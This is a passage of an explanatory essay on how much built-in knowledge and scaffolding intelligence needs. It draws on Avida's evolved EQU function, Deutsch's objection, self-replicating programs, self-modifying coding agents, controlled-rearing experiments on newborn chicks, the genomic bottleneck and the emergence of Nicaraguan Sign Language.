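The rewards multiplied together. An organism that performed all eight simpler functions would run about a million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none, and performing EQU as well would multiply its speed by another 32. An organism earned no reward for a function if even one of the 32 bits was wrong, and repeating a function earned nothing more.

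EQU is the hardest function on the list. One way to compute it with five NANDs, writing ↑ for NAND, is

$$c=A\uparrow B,\quad d=A\uparrow c,\quad e=B\uparrow c,\quad x=d\uparrow e,\quad \text{EQU}=x\uparrow x.$$

Here c is the NAND function, d and e are the two forms of OR_N, and x is XOR. So every intermediate result on this route is a function that the researchers rewarded.

### Taking the rewards away

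When all nine functions earned energy, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations (46%). The researchers then ran ten populations in each of 36 other environments, each without the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), including at least one in every environment. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance. So no particular simpler function, or pair of them, had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve.

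Finally, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and none of 50 populations evolved it. A difference this large between the two environments would arise by chance fewer than five times in a billion. The populations failed even though they tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones each, compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded. They tested more because their programs tended to stay short and reproduce quickly.

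The 50 failures don't rule out EQU evolving this way. If each population had a 1 in 20 chance of evolving it, all 50 would still fail about 8% of the time. But the true odds are probably far lower, because there are about 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> possible programs of the ancestor's length alone. If only EQU is rewarded, an organism with most of the necessary parts does no better than one with none, which is the same problem that gradient descent has with parity.

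### A useful mistake

Lenski and colleagues could trace an organism's complete ancestry, and they studied one successful population in detail. In that population, EQU first appeared at the 111th step in the line of descent, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of those 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful.

The mutation at the 110th step was one of the worst. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever carried this version of the program, but one of them produced the offspring that could perform EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the researchers reversed it in that offspring, which then could no longer perform EQU. They found the same kind of dependence in two of the other 22 populations that evolved EQU. A trainer who rejected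 every change that lowered the score would have blocked all three routes to EQU.

The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. The last mutation was therefore a small addition that completed a mechanism selection had mostly assembled for simpler functions, which explains why EQU never appeared when those functions went unrewarded.

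### Did the researchers stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a feature that organisms could build from other useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good defence of Darwin, since biologists do not claim that eyes appeared in a single jump. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to evolve a machine intelligence, because someone may have to make sure that the intermediate stages are useful.

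The researchers rewarded every logic function of one or two inputs except ECHO, which needs no NANDs, rather than picking out a path to EQU. In this respect the rewards resemble nature, where many abilities are useful at once, whatever they may lead to later. For example, a patch of light-sensitive skin can help an animal even if none of its descendants ever has an eye.

The doubling scale is harder to defend as a model of nature. The researchers knew how many NANDs each function required and set the rewards accordingly, so an organism usually gained by giving up a simple function for a harder one. This scale mattered because 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU also destroyed at least one function the parent could perform. No rule in nature makes complicated abilities more beneficial, and many parasites have prospered by losing organs.

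The rewards are therefore scaffolding, like the milestone rewards that some researchers give to game-playing programs, but a weak form of it, because they didn't show the organisms how to perform any function. The argument from evolution depends on whether conditions on Earth happened to provide something similar on the way to intelligence, with abilities that were each useful and that later abilities could reuse. The evidence from crows and octopuses suggests that they did for much of the way, but it doesn't show whether they did for the last part.

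### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch suspects that the knowledge in an evolved program may come from its programmer. In chapter 7 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he considers robots that "evolve" the ability to walk. A researcher builds the robot, writes the subroutines that evolution may combine, decides what counts as good walking, and changes the set-up if the robot keeps falling over. When the robot walks, evolution may only have adjusted a solution the researcher had nearly finished.

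The question is awkward for Deutsch's own theory. According to the podcast notes *Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge*, he recognises only two sources of knowledge in the known universe, natural selection and human minds. Artificial evolution looks like natural selection, but a human mind has arranged it. The blog post *agi and the beginning of infinity* reports that Deutsch thinks watching the finished program cannot show how much knowledge was in the input and how much the program created.

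Deutsch therefore proposes removing the programmer's contribution by filling the robot's evolving program with random numbers instead of carefully designed subroutines, then seeing whether it ever learns to walk. He expects that it would not, and accepts that success would prove him wrong. In the book he adds that the program's language would have to evolve along with the walking, as he believes the genetic code evolved along with living things.

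Avida does not pass this test, since people wrote its language, its ancestor and its rewards. But it offers a partial reply, because an experimenter can learn more by removing one contribution at a time than by only watching the result. Lenski and colleagues did not know that losing NAND would help to produce EQU, and the 23 successful populations found many different solutions, so the details of those solutions did not come from the researchers. Deutsch could correctly answer that the list of rewards did come from them, and that evolution failed without it. Knowledge of how to perform EQU evolved, but people supplied the environment in which it could accumulate.

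A failure in Deutsch's own test would also be weak evidence for his view, because natural evolution had vastly more time and material than any laboratory can offer, although a success would be strong evidence against it.

Deutsch's essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, argues more broadly that people create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that nobody can program a machine to do this until philosophers understand how it works. Deutsch adds that since humans have this ability and apes lack it, the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, so a single idea might be enough. The Avida results suggest caution. In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the parent of the first organism to perform EQU was only one mutation away, but that mutation was useless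 without the many instructions already in place. A small genetic difference between apes and people might likewise depend on a great deal that apes already have.

A commenter in *Creative blocks*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, replied that creativity must be some form of search, so the way forward is to find better search and learning algorithms. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, a 2019 essay, Deutsch agrees that a person's quest for understanding is in a broad sense a search, but says it has no predetermined goal, because people invent and revise their goals along the way. He concludes that anyone who wants to create general intelligence must no longer train programs to meet a testable objective. He also asks whether general intelligence could evolve from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He does not rule this out, but thinks success would involve vast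 suffering, and that the population might end up with a culture that suppresses all new ideas.

### Evolution without a fitness function

Alastair Channon, then a master's student at the University of Sussex, had already tried to do without an objective in *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence* (1996). Most artificial evolution uses a fitness function, a formula used to score each candidate and select which ones reproduce. Channon argued that this cannot work for intelligence, because nobody can specify what intelligence is. Natural evolution has no such formula, and an organism's rivals keep changing what it takes to survive.

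Channon built a small world on a grid whose opposite edges were joined, and used no formula to score the organisms in it. Each organism had a neural network that grew from its genes. Five of the network's outputs triggered actions: mating with the organism in front, killing it, turning left, turning right and moving forward.

In a typical run, the organisms first bred at random until their genes were long enough to alter their networks. The first successful organisms spun on the spot and tried to mate with, or kill, whatever came in front of them. Killers that also moved forward did well against the spinners. As the population thinned out, networks appeared with internal loops that kept an organism active when it had no neighbours to stimulate it. Channon sometimes thought that organisms were recognising their own kind and sparing them, but the networks were too tangled for him to be sure.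 The end usually came quickly. Efficient killers wiped out most of the population and then died, apparently when they ran into killers that could only rotate. The few survivors could not move, so they could not meet to breed, and evolution stopped.

A later version called Geb lasted longer. Channon and Damper report in *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents* that in every run, the first species to dominate turned in circles while fighting and mating, and its members kept one another active. Then "rebels" evolved, which turned to face the circling organisms and held their direction while attacking. Counts of matings and killings suggested that more species followed, but Channon and Damper could not work out what these species were doing and found it hard to tell whether anything new was still emerging.

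A final measure of success is not a hint, and by giving it up Channon lost the simplest way to find out whether the search was making progress. This is a serious drawback of his method. He still supplied a good deal, including the five actions, the type of neuron and the rules by which networks grew. In Geb, every agent was born with a three-neuron network that made it reproduce. Channon and Damper claimed only very rudimentary social intelligence.

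### Replicators from random bytes

Avida and Geb both began with organisms that could reproduce. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead began with a "primordial soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a language where only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In every round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program, and separated the halves again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other as they ran. There was no fitness function, but in 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

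Whether self-copying programs arose depended on the language. None arose in a minimal language called SUBLEQ, although they are possible in it. The shortest ones that people have written for such languages are much longer, so chance is less likely to produce them. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the rules for interpreting the programs stayed fixed, so people had supplied those too.

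Agüera y Arcas and colleagues believed that self-replicators arose mainly because the programs modified themselves and each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that included two of the same researchers, have since found that generating random programs and testing them can do as well or better. Working in *BFF*, they developed a detector that recognises a self-replicator when it first appears, long before it takes over, and then compared the soup with this random process.

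| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| The interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random, but half the bytes are instructions on average | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long. If a program starts reading and writing at positions 64 bytes apart, its copy lines up with the neighbouring program. Someone who knows this can give the search a hint by making that single byte value more common, which makes the search almost five times as fast.

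Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between these programs is not an unusually powerful way to search. Interaction lets a replicator spread, but the first replicator can be a string of bytes that arises by chance, without any history. This fits an older result by the computer scientist John Koza, who found self-replicating programs by random search, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts. When Knierim and colleagues stopped the soup from assembling long strings out of pieces it had copied before, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. EQU, by contrast, depended on parts that selection had preserved over many generations. So replication can begin without a designed ancestor or a fitness function, but these experiments explain only a short step. The programs later competed in increasingly complex ways, but they acquired nothing like general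 capability.

### Evolving the learning algorithm

Other researchers have kept the fitness function but removed the building blocks. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) aimed to evolve complete machine-learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, whereas earlier automated searches had mostly rearranged expert-designed components. Each candidate had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from examples. All three began empty, and mutations added, removed or changed operations. The candidates that predicted best on small test problems became the parents of later ones.

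Evolution rediscovered simple neural networks trained by gradient descent. The best algorithms evolved on tasks made from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, outperformed those networks. These algorithms used techniques also used by human researchers, such as averaging the parameters during training. When data were scarce, evolution produced something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not memorise its examples.

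This is evidence that people don't have to write the learning algorithm themselves, since nobody put gradient descent into the search. But the researchers did provide labelled examples, a score for every candidate, the three-part frame and a set of operations suited to the job. Real and colleagues called their successes preliminary, and the algorithms they evolved learned narrow classification tasks, mostly with techniques that people had already invented.

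### AI-generating algorithms

In 2019, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed combining several searches of this kind into what he called an AI-generating algorithm, as an alternative to building general AI by hand from parts that people discover one at a time. The algorithm would search for a neural network's structure, its learning algorithm, and the environments in which it learns. Clune relied on the argument from evolution, but he was willing to use human knowledge to reduce the computation needed.

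The search for environments bears most directly on Avida, because it would automate the experimenters' job of arranging useful intermediate stages. Clune had worked on an example, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), with Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. POET evolves obstacle courses together with two-legged simulated walkers, keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and regularly tests walkers from one course on another. Some of its walkers mastered courses on which the same training method failed, both when it started from scratch and when the researchers gave it a direct sequence of courses from easy to hard. This kind of search is called open-ended because it is meant to keep producing new problems and solutions instead of stopping at a fixed goal. POET's courses could vary only in a few ways that people had chosen, such as the width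 of gaps and the height of stumps, and its walkers learned only to walk.

More recent work in this line uses language models. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, a programming agent rewrites its own code, and the researchers test each new version on real software problems. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones, and any of them can become a parent. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50%. The system did worse without the archive or without self-modification. The best agent's ancestors included versions that scored below their parents, much like the EQU lineage in Avida.

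*Hyperagents*, by Zhang, Clune and other colleagues, extended the method in 2026 by also letting the system rewrite the procedure that proposes the changes. The researchers tried it on tasks outside programming, such as reviewing scientific papers. The system added a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance, and some of these improvements carried over from one kind of task to another.

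These systems have moved further from blind evolution as they have become more capable. Mutations in Avida were random, and almost all were harmful or useless. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, a language model pretrained on human text and code proposes each change, so the mutations reintroduce most of the human knowledge that earlier experimenters tried to remove.

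## Newborn chicks: knowledge supplied before learning starts

A newborn animal also starts with what it inherits from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If this inheritance includes detailed knowledge of the world, a machine may need the same knowledge from its designer, but if it is mostly an ability to learn, the designer has much less to supply.

Domestic chicks are better subjects than human babies for studying what is known before learning starts. They walk on their first day and can live without a parent. Babies can hardly move for months, and raising one in an empty room would be unethical.

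### A world with one object in it

In controlled rearing, an experimenter controls everything an animal sees from the moment it can see. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) describes how this works with chicks. The eggs sit in a dark incubator. After hatching, someone wearing night-vision goggles carries each chick, still in darkness, to its own chamber, 66 cm long and 42 cm wide. Two facing walls are computer screens, and the chamber contains no solid objects. Even the food is loose grain, chosen because it has no fixed shape. Cameras in the ceiling record the chick's position nine times a second, day and night.

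Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see and try to stay near it. In nature this is usually the mother hen, as the review *Origins of Knowledge* notes, but a shape on a screen also works. Researchers can therefore test a chick without training it. One screen shows the imprinted object and the other an unfamiliar one, and a trial counts as correct if the chick spends more time near the imprinted object. Chance performance is 50%. Chicks stop learning about the object after a critical period, so a long series of trials barely changes what they know.

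In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, the psychologist Justin Wood (2013) used this method to test whether 35 chicks could recognise an object from angles they had never seen. Each chick spent its first week with a single object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, it saw the object from the old range of angles and from 11 new ranges. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the old angles, so on most trials it matched what the chick had seen before more closely, pixel by pixel, than the familiar object did. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, later compared 23 of these chicks with machines and reported that 87% of the chicks recognised their object from new angles.

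Wood and Wood then showed ten chicks only three images of the object, 15 degrees apart, changing once a second. Over 189 trials each, the chicks chose the right object 59% of the time, and six of the ten did better than chance individually. All ten had imprinted, so the other four were attached to something they couldn't reliably recognise from a new angle. The task was harder than 59% suggests, since a program that simply compared pixels would have been right for only 20% of the sets of angles.

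*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments in which chicks learned to recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects, even when the drawings rotated a full 360 degrees.

Wood concluded in 2013 that newborn brains come with mechanisms for recognising objects from any angle, but he has since changed his mind because of evidence from machines.

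### Hidden objects and walking hens

Object permanence is the expectation that things still exist when they are out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought human infants acquired it at eight or nine months, because younger babies do not search for hidden things. Later researchers used easier tasks and found signs of it in the first few months.

According to the review *Thinking chickens*, chicks as young as two days old pass some tests with completely hidden objects and fail others. Cinzia Chiandetti and the neuroscientist Giorgio Vallortigara found that chicks chose the correct screen when the hidden object was a red ball on which they had imprinted. In other experiments, chicks had trouble working out where a ball would end up from the direction it was moving when it disappeared.

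In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks for four days with one object that moved around an empty virtual room. Nothing ever passed behind anything else, so the chicks could not learn object permanence by watching. Then two virtual screens rose from the floor. In the easier test, the object moved behind one of them. In the harder test, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it away, so the chick never saw the object move. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object in the easier test, and seven did in the harder one.

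The researchers next tried to teach chicks the opposite. Four chicks grew up in a natural world and four in an impossible one, where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind the other. The impossible rule was as regular as the natural one, and the chicks saw thousands of examples without exception. In the test, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen where the object had disappeared. Four chicks per group is very few, but the result held for each chick individually.

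This inductive bias is strong enough to cause mistakes. The chicks behaved as if they could not learn the rule of the impossible world. Experience still has some influence. Wood and colleagues point out that chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps from place to place later do badly on tests of object permanence; only the hidden jumps had no effect.

Chicks also have unlearned preferences. Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato reported in 2005 that newly hatched chicks with no visual experience preferred to approach points of light that moved like a walking hen rather than the same points moving at random. The chicks also preferred points that moved like a cat, so the preference is not specific to hens. This crude innate knowledge directs a chick towards things that move like animals, and the chick learns the details through imprinting.

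### Networks raised in the same chamber

Recognising an object after seeing it from one side suggests that a chick has prior knowledge of objects only if a learner without that knowledge could not do the same with the same experience. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. They rebuilt Wood's chambers in a video game engine, moved a virtual agent with a head-mounted camera around them, and trained networks on up to 80,000 of its pictures for each rearing condition. The networks had no earlier training, and the pictures had no labels.

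Some of the networks learned from time. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, explain the method for a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. The network turns the picture at time *t* into a list of numbers, *z<sub>t</sub>*. Training makes this list more similar to those for the next two pictures, and less similar to the others, by reducing the error

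$$L_t=-\log\frac{e^{s(z_t,z_{t+1})/\tau}+e^{s(z_t,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{s(z_t,z_k)/\tau}}.$$

Here *s* measures how similar two lists are, and τ is a constant that sets how much differences in similarity count. The three pictures span about 300 milliseconds. The training doesn't specify what an object is, but pictures taken a fraction of a second apart usually show the same thing from slightly different angles, so a network that gives them similar lists learns to ignore the angle.

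The researchers then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. With this help, most of the transformers matched or beat the chicks. Convolutional networks, which have a built-in structure that applies the same small detectors all over a picture, beat the transformers by 7.3 percentage points when both used time-based learning. Most of the time-based networks also did better and worse at the same angles as the chicks.

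Pandey and colleagues measured how much of this success came from the structure by testing convolutional networks before and after training.

| Convolutional network | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of each picture | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of each picture | 76.1% | 80.3% |

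The largest network scored 76% without having seen anything. It had only a useful pattern of wiring, though an observer who knew only the score might have credited it with innate knowledge of objects. The smallest network began close to chance and learned to do about as well, so built-in structure and learning can partly replace each other.

The comparison with chicks favored the networks in several ways. The classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, which in the main test covered 11 of the 12 sets of angles, while the chicks received no labels. This difference is less important because the classifier still performed well above chance when trained on only one set of angles, and a version without labels also worked for the convolutional network and three of the four transformers.

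The number of images is harder to compare. If a newborn chick takes in ten images a second and sleeps half the time, it sees about 430,000 on its first day and 3 million in its first week. The networks trained on at most 80,000 images but processed each one a hundred times, for up to 8 million viewings.

The researchers also programmed the agent to keep the object in the centre of its view as it crossed the chamber. A chick has to look at the object of its own accord, so this programming gave the networks the benefit of a chick's interest without requiring them to have any.

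Pak and colleagues had already raised 312 virtual agents that chose their own movements in copies of the chambers. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, with rewards for seeing or encountering something new. When given a choice between the imprinted object and a blank screen, the chicks spent 88% of their time near the object and the agents spent 59%. All of the chicks imprinted, compared with 37% of the agents. Only 5% of the agents recognised the object from new angles, and 21% preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like the picture they had grown up with.

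Imprinting is an attraction to something familiar, so a reward for novelty is an odd way to produce it, and engineers could build better agents than these. But similar networks can learn to recognise the object when someone else points the camera, so the agents seem to have failed more because they lacked the right motive than because they couldn't see. Evolution gives a chick the urge to stay near one thing and keep looking at it, which provides the images the chick can learn from.

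In the 2024 paper, Wood and his co-authors withdrew his earlier conclusion. They now think that the newborn brain needs only a powerful, general way of learning from what it sees over time. The results from the networks support this for object recognition, though a machine's ability to learn a task doesn't prove that chicks learn it too. The object permanence results are evidence against this view, because a learner that simply adapted to the sequences of events it saw should have learned the rule of the impossible world, and the chicks did not.

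### How much fits in a genome

Zador, the neuroscientist who gave the example of the fly and the swatter, thinks AI researchers give learning too much credit. In "A Critique of Pure Learning" (2019), he argues that most animal behaviour comes from brain wiring that evolution has shaped, rather than from learning during the animal's life. But each generation has to grow this wiring again from DNA, so the instructions for it must fit in the genome.

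Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, which means that the genome can hold at most

$$3\times10^{9}\times 2=6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits},$$

or 750 megabytes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each connected to about a thousand others. It takes about 36 bits to name one neuron out of 86 billion, so a list of all the connections would need

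$$8.6\times10^{10}\times10^{3}\times36\approx3\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}.$$

This is about 500,000 times what the genome can hold, and it leaves out how strong each connection is. The roundworm *C. elegans*, however, has only 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections. Listing these connections takes about 60,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

A large brain must therefore grow from rules that each determine many connections, such as a rule that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and in Nautilus he compares the genome to a study guide that reduces a long book to its main points. He also sees an advantage in the limit, because rules that have to be short are more likely to be general.

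In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) imitated the bottleneck. They labeled each neuron in an ordinary network and trained a much smaller network to calculate the strength of every connection from the labels of the two neurons at its ends. The small network acted as the genome and the large one as the brain. They compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the networks rebuilt from this compressed form could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before doing any learning of their own. On complex tasks, but not on simple ones, the compression also made it easier for the networks to learn something new.

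So a short code can pass on a lot of ability, but in these experiments the ability came from ordinary training on tasks that people had prepared. Shuvaev and colleagues showed how a network can inherit a hint, but evolution also had to find the hint. The same limitation applies to a demonstration from Zador's laboratory, in which his student Nikhil Bhattasali copied part of the wiring of *C. elegans*, about two dozen neurons, into a virtual worm. The worm then learned to swim much faster than it did without the wiring.

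A genome of 750 megabytes is far too small to specify the brain connection by connection, but it is six times as large as the memory that Hillis guessed a humanlike machine would need. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, and even that part could hold many rules about objects, faces and places. The genome's size doesn't settle whether those rules contain knowledge of the world or only a good way to acquire it.

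### Core knowledge or learning from scratch

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who co-authored the experiment with the impossible world, thinks babies and many other animals are born with knowledge. In her theory of core knowledge, they have a few specialised systems from birth, each for one subject, such as objects, places or number. The system for objects represents them as connected things that move along continuous paths. Supporters of such theories usually assume that a newborn's experience is too sparse and noisy for a general learner to discover these principles so early.

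The trained networks weaken that assumption, because even a bare white chamber provided enough images for them to learn to recognise an object. The impossible-world experiment is much better evidence for Spelke's view, because the chicks expected objects to persist before they could have seen this happen and still expected it after thousands of counterexamples.

Steven Byrnes, who expects people to write a general AI's learning algorithm by hand, divides the brain into two parts. In *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, he lists the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and amygdala among the regions that learn from scratch, meaning that their connections start out random and hold no knowledge of the world. He thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus mainly run algorithms that evolution produced, rather than learning.

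Byrnes suspects that the chicks' behaviour comes from the brainstem. One region of it, called the optic tectum in birds, helps to turn the eyes and head towards anything that deserves attention. He suggests that this region keeps a rough map of where something worth approaching may be, and shifts the map with any movement it detects. A chick with such a map would wait where the object disappeared, even if it had no idea that hidden objects still exist. The same mechanism might explain the chicks' behaviour in the harder test, because the spot marked on the map would move with the sliding screen.

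Byrnes describes this as a hunch in a quick blog post. It has some support from rats that have had their cortex removed. They can still swim to a platform they can see, but as he recalls the research, they fail when it is just below the surface and they have to work out its position from distant landmarks. The chicks raised with visibly jumping objects are harder for him to explain, since experience should not damage a fixed algorithm. However, he allows for some adjustable settings, and those chicks may have failed for another reason, such as a poor memory of what their object looked like.

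Byrnes and Spelke disagree partly about where the innate knowledge is and how much it covers. Both can accept that a chick hatches with something that works only in a world where objects do not teleport. Spelke would treat it as a foundation for later thought about objects, whereas for Byrnes it may be a reflex that guides the animal while the cortex learns about objects by itself.

A chick may also learn before it hatches. Long before the eyes open, bursts of activity spread across the retina in waves, without any light. Wood and colleagues note that each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much like an object. They suggest that the brain might learn from these waves to expect continuity, and that a critical period could then fix the expectation so that later evidence cannot change it.

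Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tried the first half of this idea. They trained small transformers on up to 160,000 pictures from a simulator of retinal waves, adjusted to match chicks. The training rule again linked pictures that were close together in time. Before training, no layer was particularly sensitive to edges or shapes. Afterwards, the early layers distinguished lines at different angles, the later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour, and successive layers took in larger areas of the picture. Newborn visual systems have the same organisation. The transformers did not develop it when the researchers shuffled the pictures.

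Given the shuffled control, the network's design alone is unlikely to explain the result. Pandey and colleagues conclude that genes need not be given a central role in organising the visual system. This underrates the genes, which build the retina that produces the waves. If a chick learns from these waves, evolution has supplied both its first training data and a way to learn from it. The experiment did not test object permanence, so it is still unknown whether the waves could produce the expectation that hidden objects still exist.

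### What an engineer would have to supply

Most of what evolution gives a chick concerns how to learn and what to pay attention to, which in this dispute counts as a mixture of inductive bias and scaffolding. The chick prefers things that move like animals, stays near the first one it finds, and probably links sights that follow closely on each other. Retinal waves may prepare its visual system in advance. Its expectation that hidden objects stay put is the closest it comes to inborn knowledge of a fact about the world, but this may only be a rule about where to wait. The genome does not specify which object the chick will imprint on.

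An engineer does not have to copy every item on this list. The experiments with networks suggest that a machine can do without innate knowledge of objects if it has a suitable learning rule and a good stream of pictures. They also suggest that extra structure, like that used in Go programs, mainly reduces what the machine has to learn. But someone still has to supply the rule and arrange for the pictures. The rule fits on one line, but people chose it knowing that the world changes gradually and that animals learn from this, so it is still a hint, though a very small and general one. A search might find such a rule without human help, as AutoML-Zero found gradient descent, but the engineer would have to supply the computation.

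The motive to seek out useful experience may be harder to replace than the knowledge. Pak and colleagues' agents could learn and had the same surroundings as the chicks, but most failed to become attached to the only object in their world. An engineer who wants a machine to learn from its own experience has to supply that motive, and a simple drive toward novelty was not enough even for a task that every chick manages.

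Unlike any animal, a machine can start with everything another has learned, because an engineer can copy all the parameters of a trained network into it. A hen's eggs don't carry what she has learned, so anything that every chick must have at hatching has to fit in the genome. Only the first machine has to learn about objects, and for its copies that knowledge is in effect innate.

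## Nicaraguan Sign Language: a language with no adult model

What a hen learns is not passed on in her eggs. People partly overcome this limit through imitation, teaching and, above all, language. But children normally learn language from adults, which is a large hint. Deaf children in Nicaragua grew up without this hint, and from the late 1970s they created their own language.

### The schools in Managua

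Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other. Most stayed at home with hearing relatives, and there was no sign language for them to learn. *Children Creating Language* (Senghas and Coppola, 2001) reports that a school opened in Managua in 1977 with 25 deaf pupils, and that by 1983 this school and a new vocational school for adolescents together had more than 400. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* dates the first school to 1974 and counts 251 deaf pupils there in 1983, but both accounts describe previously isolated deaf people suddenly coming together in large numbers.

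The teachers concentrated on lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success. But they let the children gesture on the buses and in the school grounds, and the children soon began to settle on shared signs. New pupils arrived every year and learned the signs from the children already there.

All the children had hearing parents, and none knew a deaf adult who could sign, so they had no language to copy. They did have human brains, the gestures that hearing people make when they talk, one another's company, and a new group of younger children each year to learn the signs. Adults had brought the children together but were trying to teach them Spanish.

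### Taking a movement apart

A ball rolling down a hill has a manner of motion (rolling) and a path (down). A gesture can show both at once, with a hand that circles as it descends. Languages usually express them separately. English uses "rolling" for the manner and "down" for the path, and speakers can combine each word with others.

Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, investigated when Nicaraguan signers began to do this. They showed an animated cartoon to 30 deaf signers, all of whom had begun signing by the age of six, and filmed each of them telling the story to another signer. The signers came from three cohorts of ten, defined by the year they first encountered the language. Ten hearing Nicaraguans also told the story in Spanish, and the researchers analysed their gestures but not their speech.

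The table covers expressions that conveyed both manner and path. Some used both methods, so a row can add up to more than 100%.

| Group | Manner and path in one movement | Manner and path one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers' gestures | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort (before 1984) | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort (1984–1993) | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort (after 1993) | 38% | 73% |

The hearing speakers never separated manner from path in their gestures, so the deaf children are unlikely to have copied the separation from them. The first cohort introduced it, and the second made it the usual way to describe a movement.

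The change created an ambiguity, because "roll" followed by "descend" could mean that something rolled and then descended. Some signers solved this by repeating the first sign, as in "roll, descend, roll". Across the three cohorts, 17 of the 30 signers used this pattern to link things that happened together, and the hearing speakers never used it in their gestures. Signers can also put the whole pattern inside a longer expression, much as English speakers put one clause inside another.

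An earlier experiment suggests that young children were the source of such changes. Senghas and Coppola filmed 24 signers, 13 who had joined the deaf community by 1983 and 11 who joined later. They studied how signers direct several signs to the same place to show that the signs concern the same person, a device that spoken languages lack. For example, if "see" and "pay" both move to the signer's left, they refer to the same man.

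The second group used the device more often than the first, 0.88 times per verb compared with 0.63, although its members had been signing for only 8 years on average and the first group's for 14. This is the opposite of what we would expect if experienced signers were developing the grammar. The researchers found this difference only among signers who had joined by the age of ten.

Each of these comparisons involved only eight people, so the numbers are rough. Still, if older signers had worked out the grammar deliberately, we would not expect the newest and youngest learners to be ahead. Senghas and Coppola suggest that one childhood may be too short to create a language, but that each new group of children can continue where the last one stopped.

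### Learning alone and learning late

Deaf people who grow up without other signers usually invent gestures, called home signs, to use with their families. These have some structure of their own. Senghas and Coppola cite research in which deaf children put their gestures in regular orders that their mothers' gestures did not have. But no individual is known to have created a complete language.

Özyürek, Furman and Goldin-Meadow (2015), in *On the way to language*, studied how home signers in Turkey describe movements. According to *Simultaneous structures in sign languages*, the signers showed manner and path in a single gesture for about half of the events, and only the path for about 35%. Home signers can express manner and path separately, but they don't usually put the two in sequence.

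The first cohort in Managua also began as home signers, with the same kind of brain and the same kind of gestures. The most obvious difference is that they had each other. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* points out that hearing people use a home signer's gestures only with the home signer. It also concludes that adult home signers, who had no access to a language, did not come to understand that someone can hold a false belief by watching other people. If so, language helps people think about one another as well as communicate.

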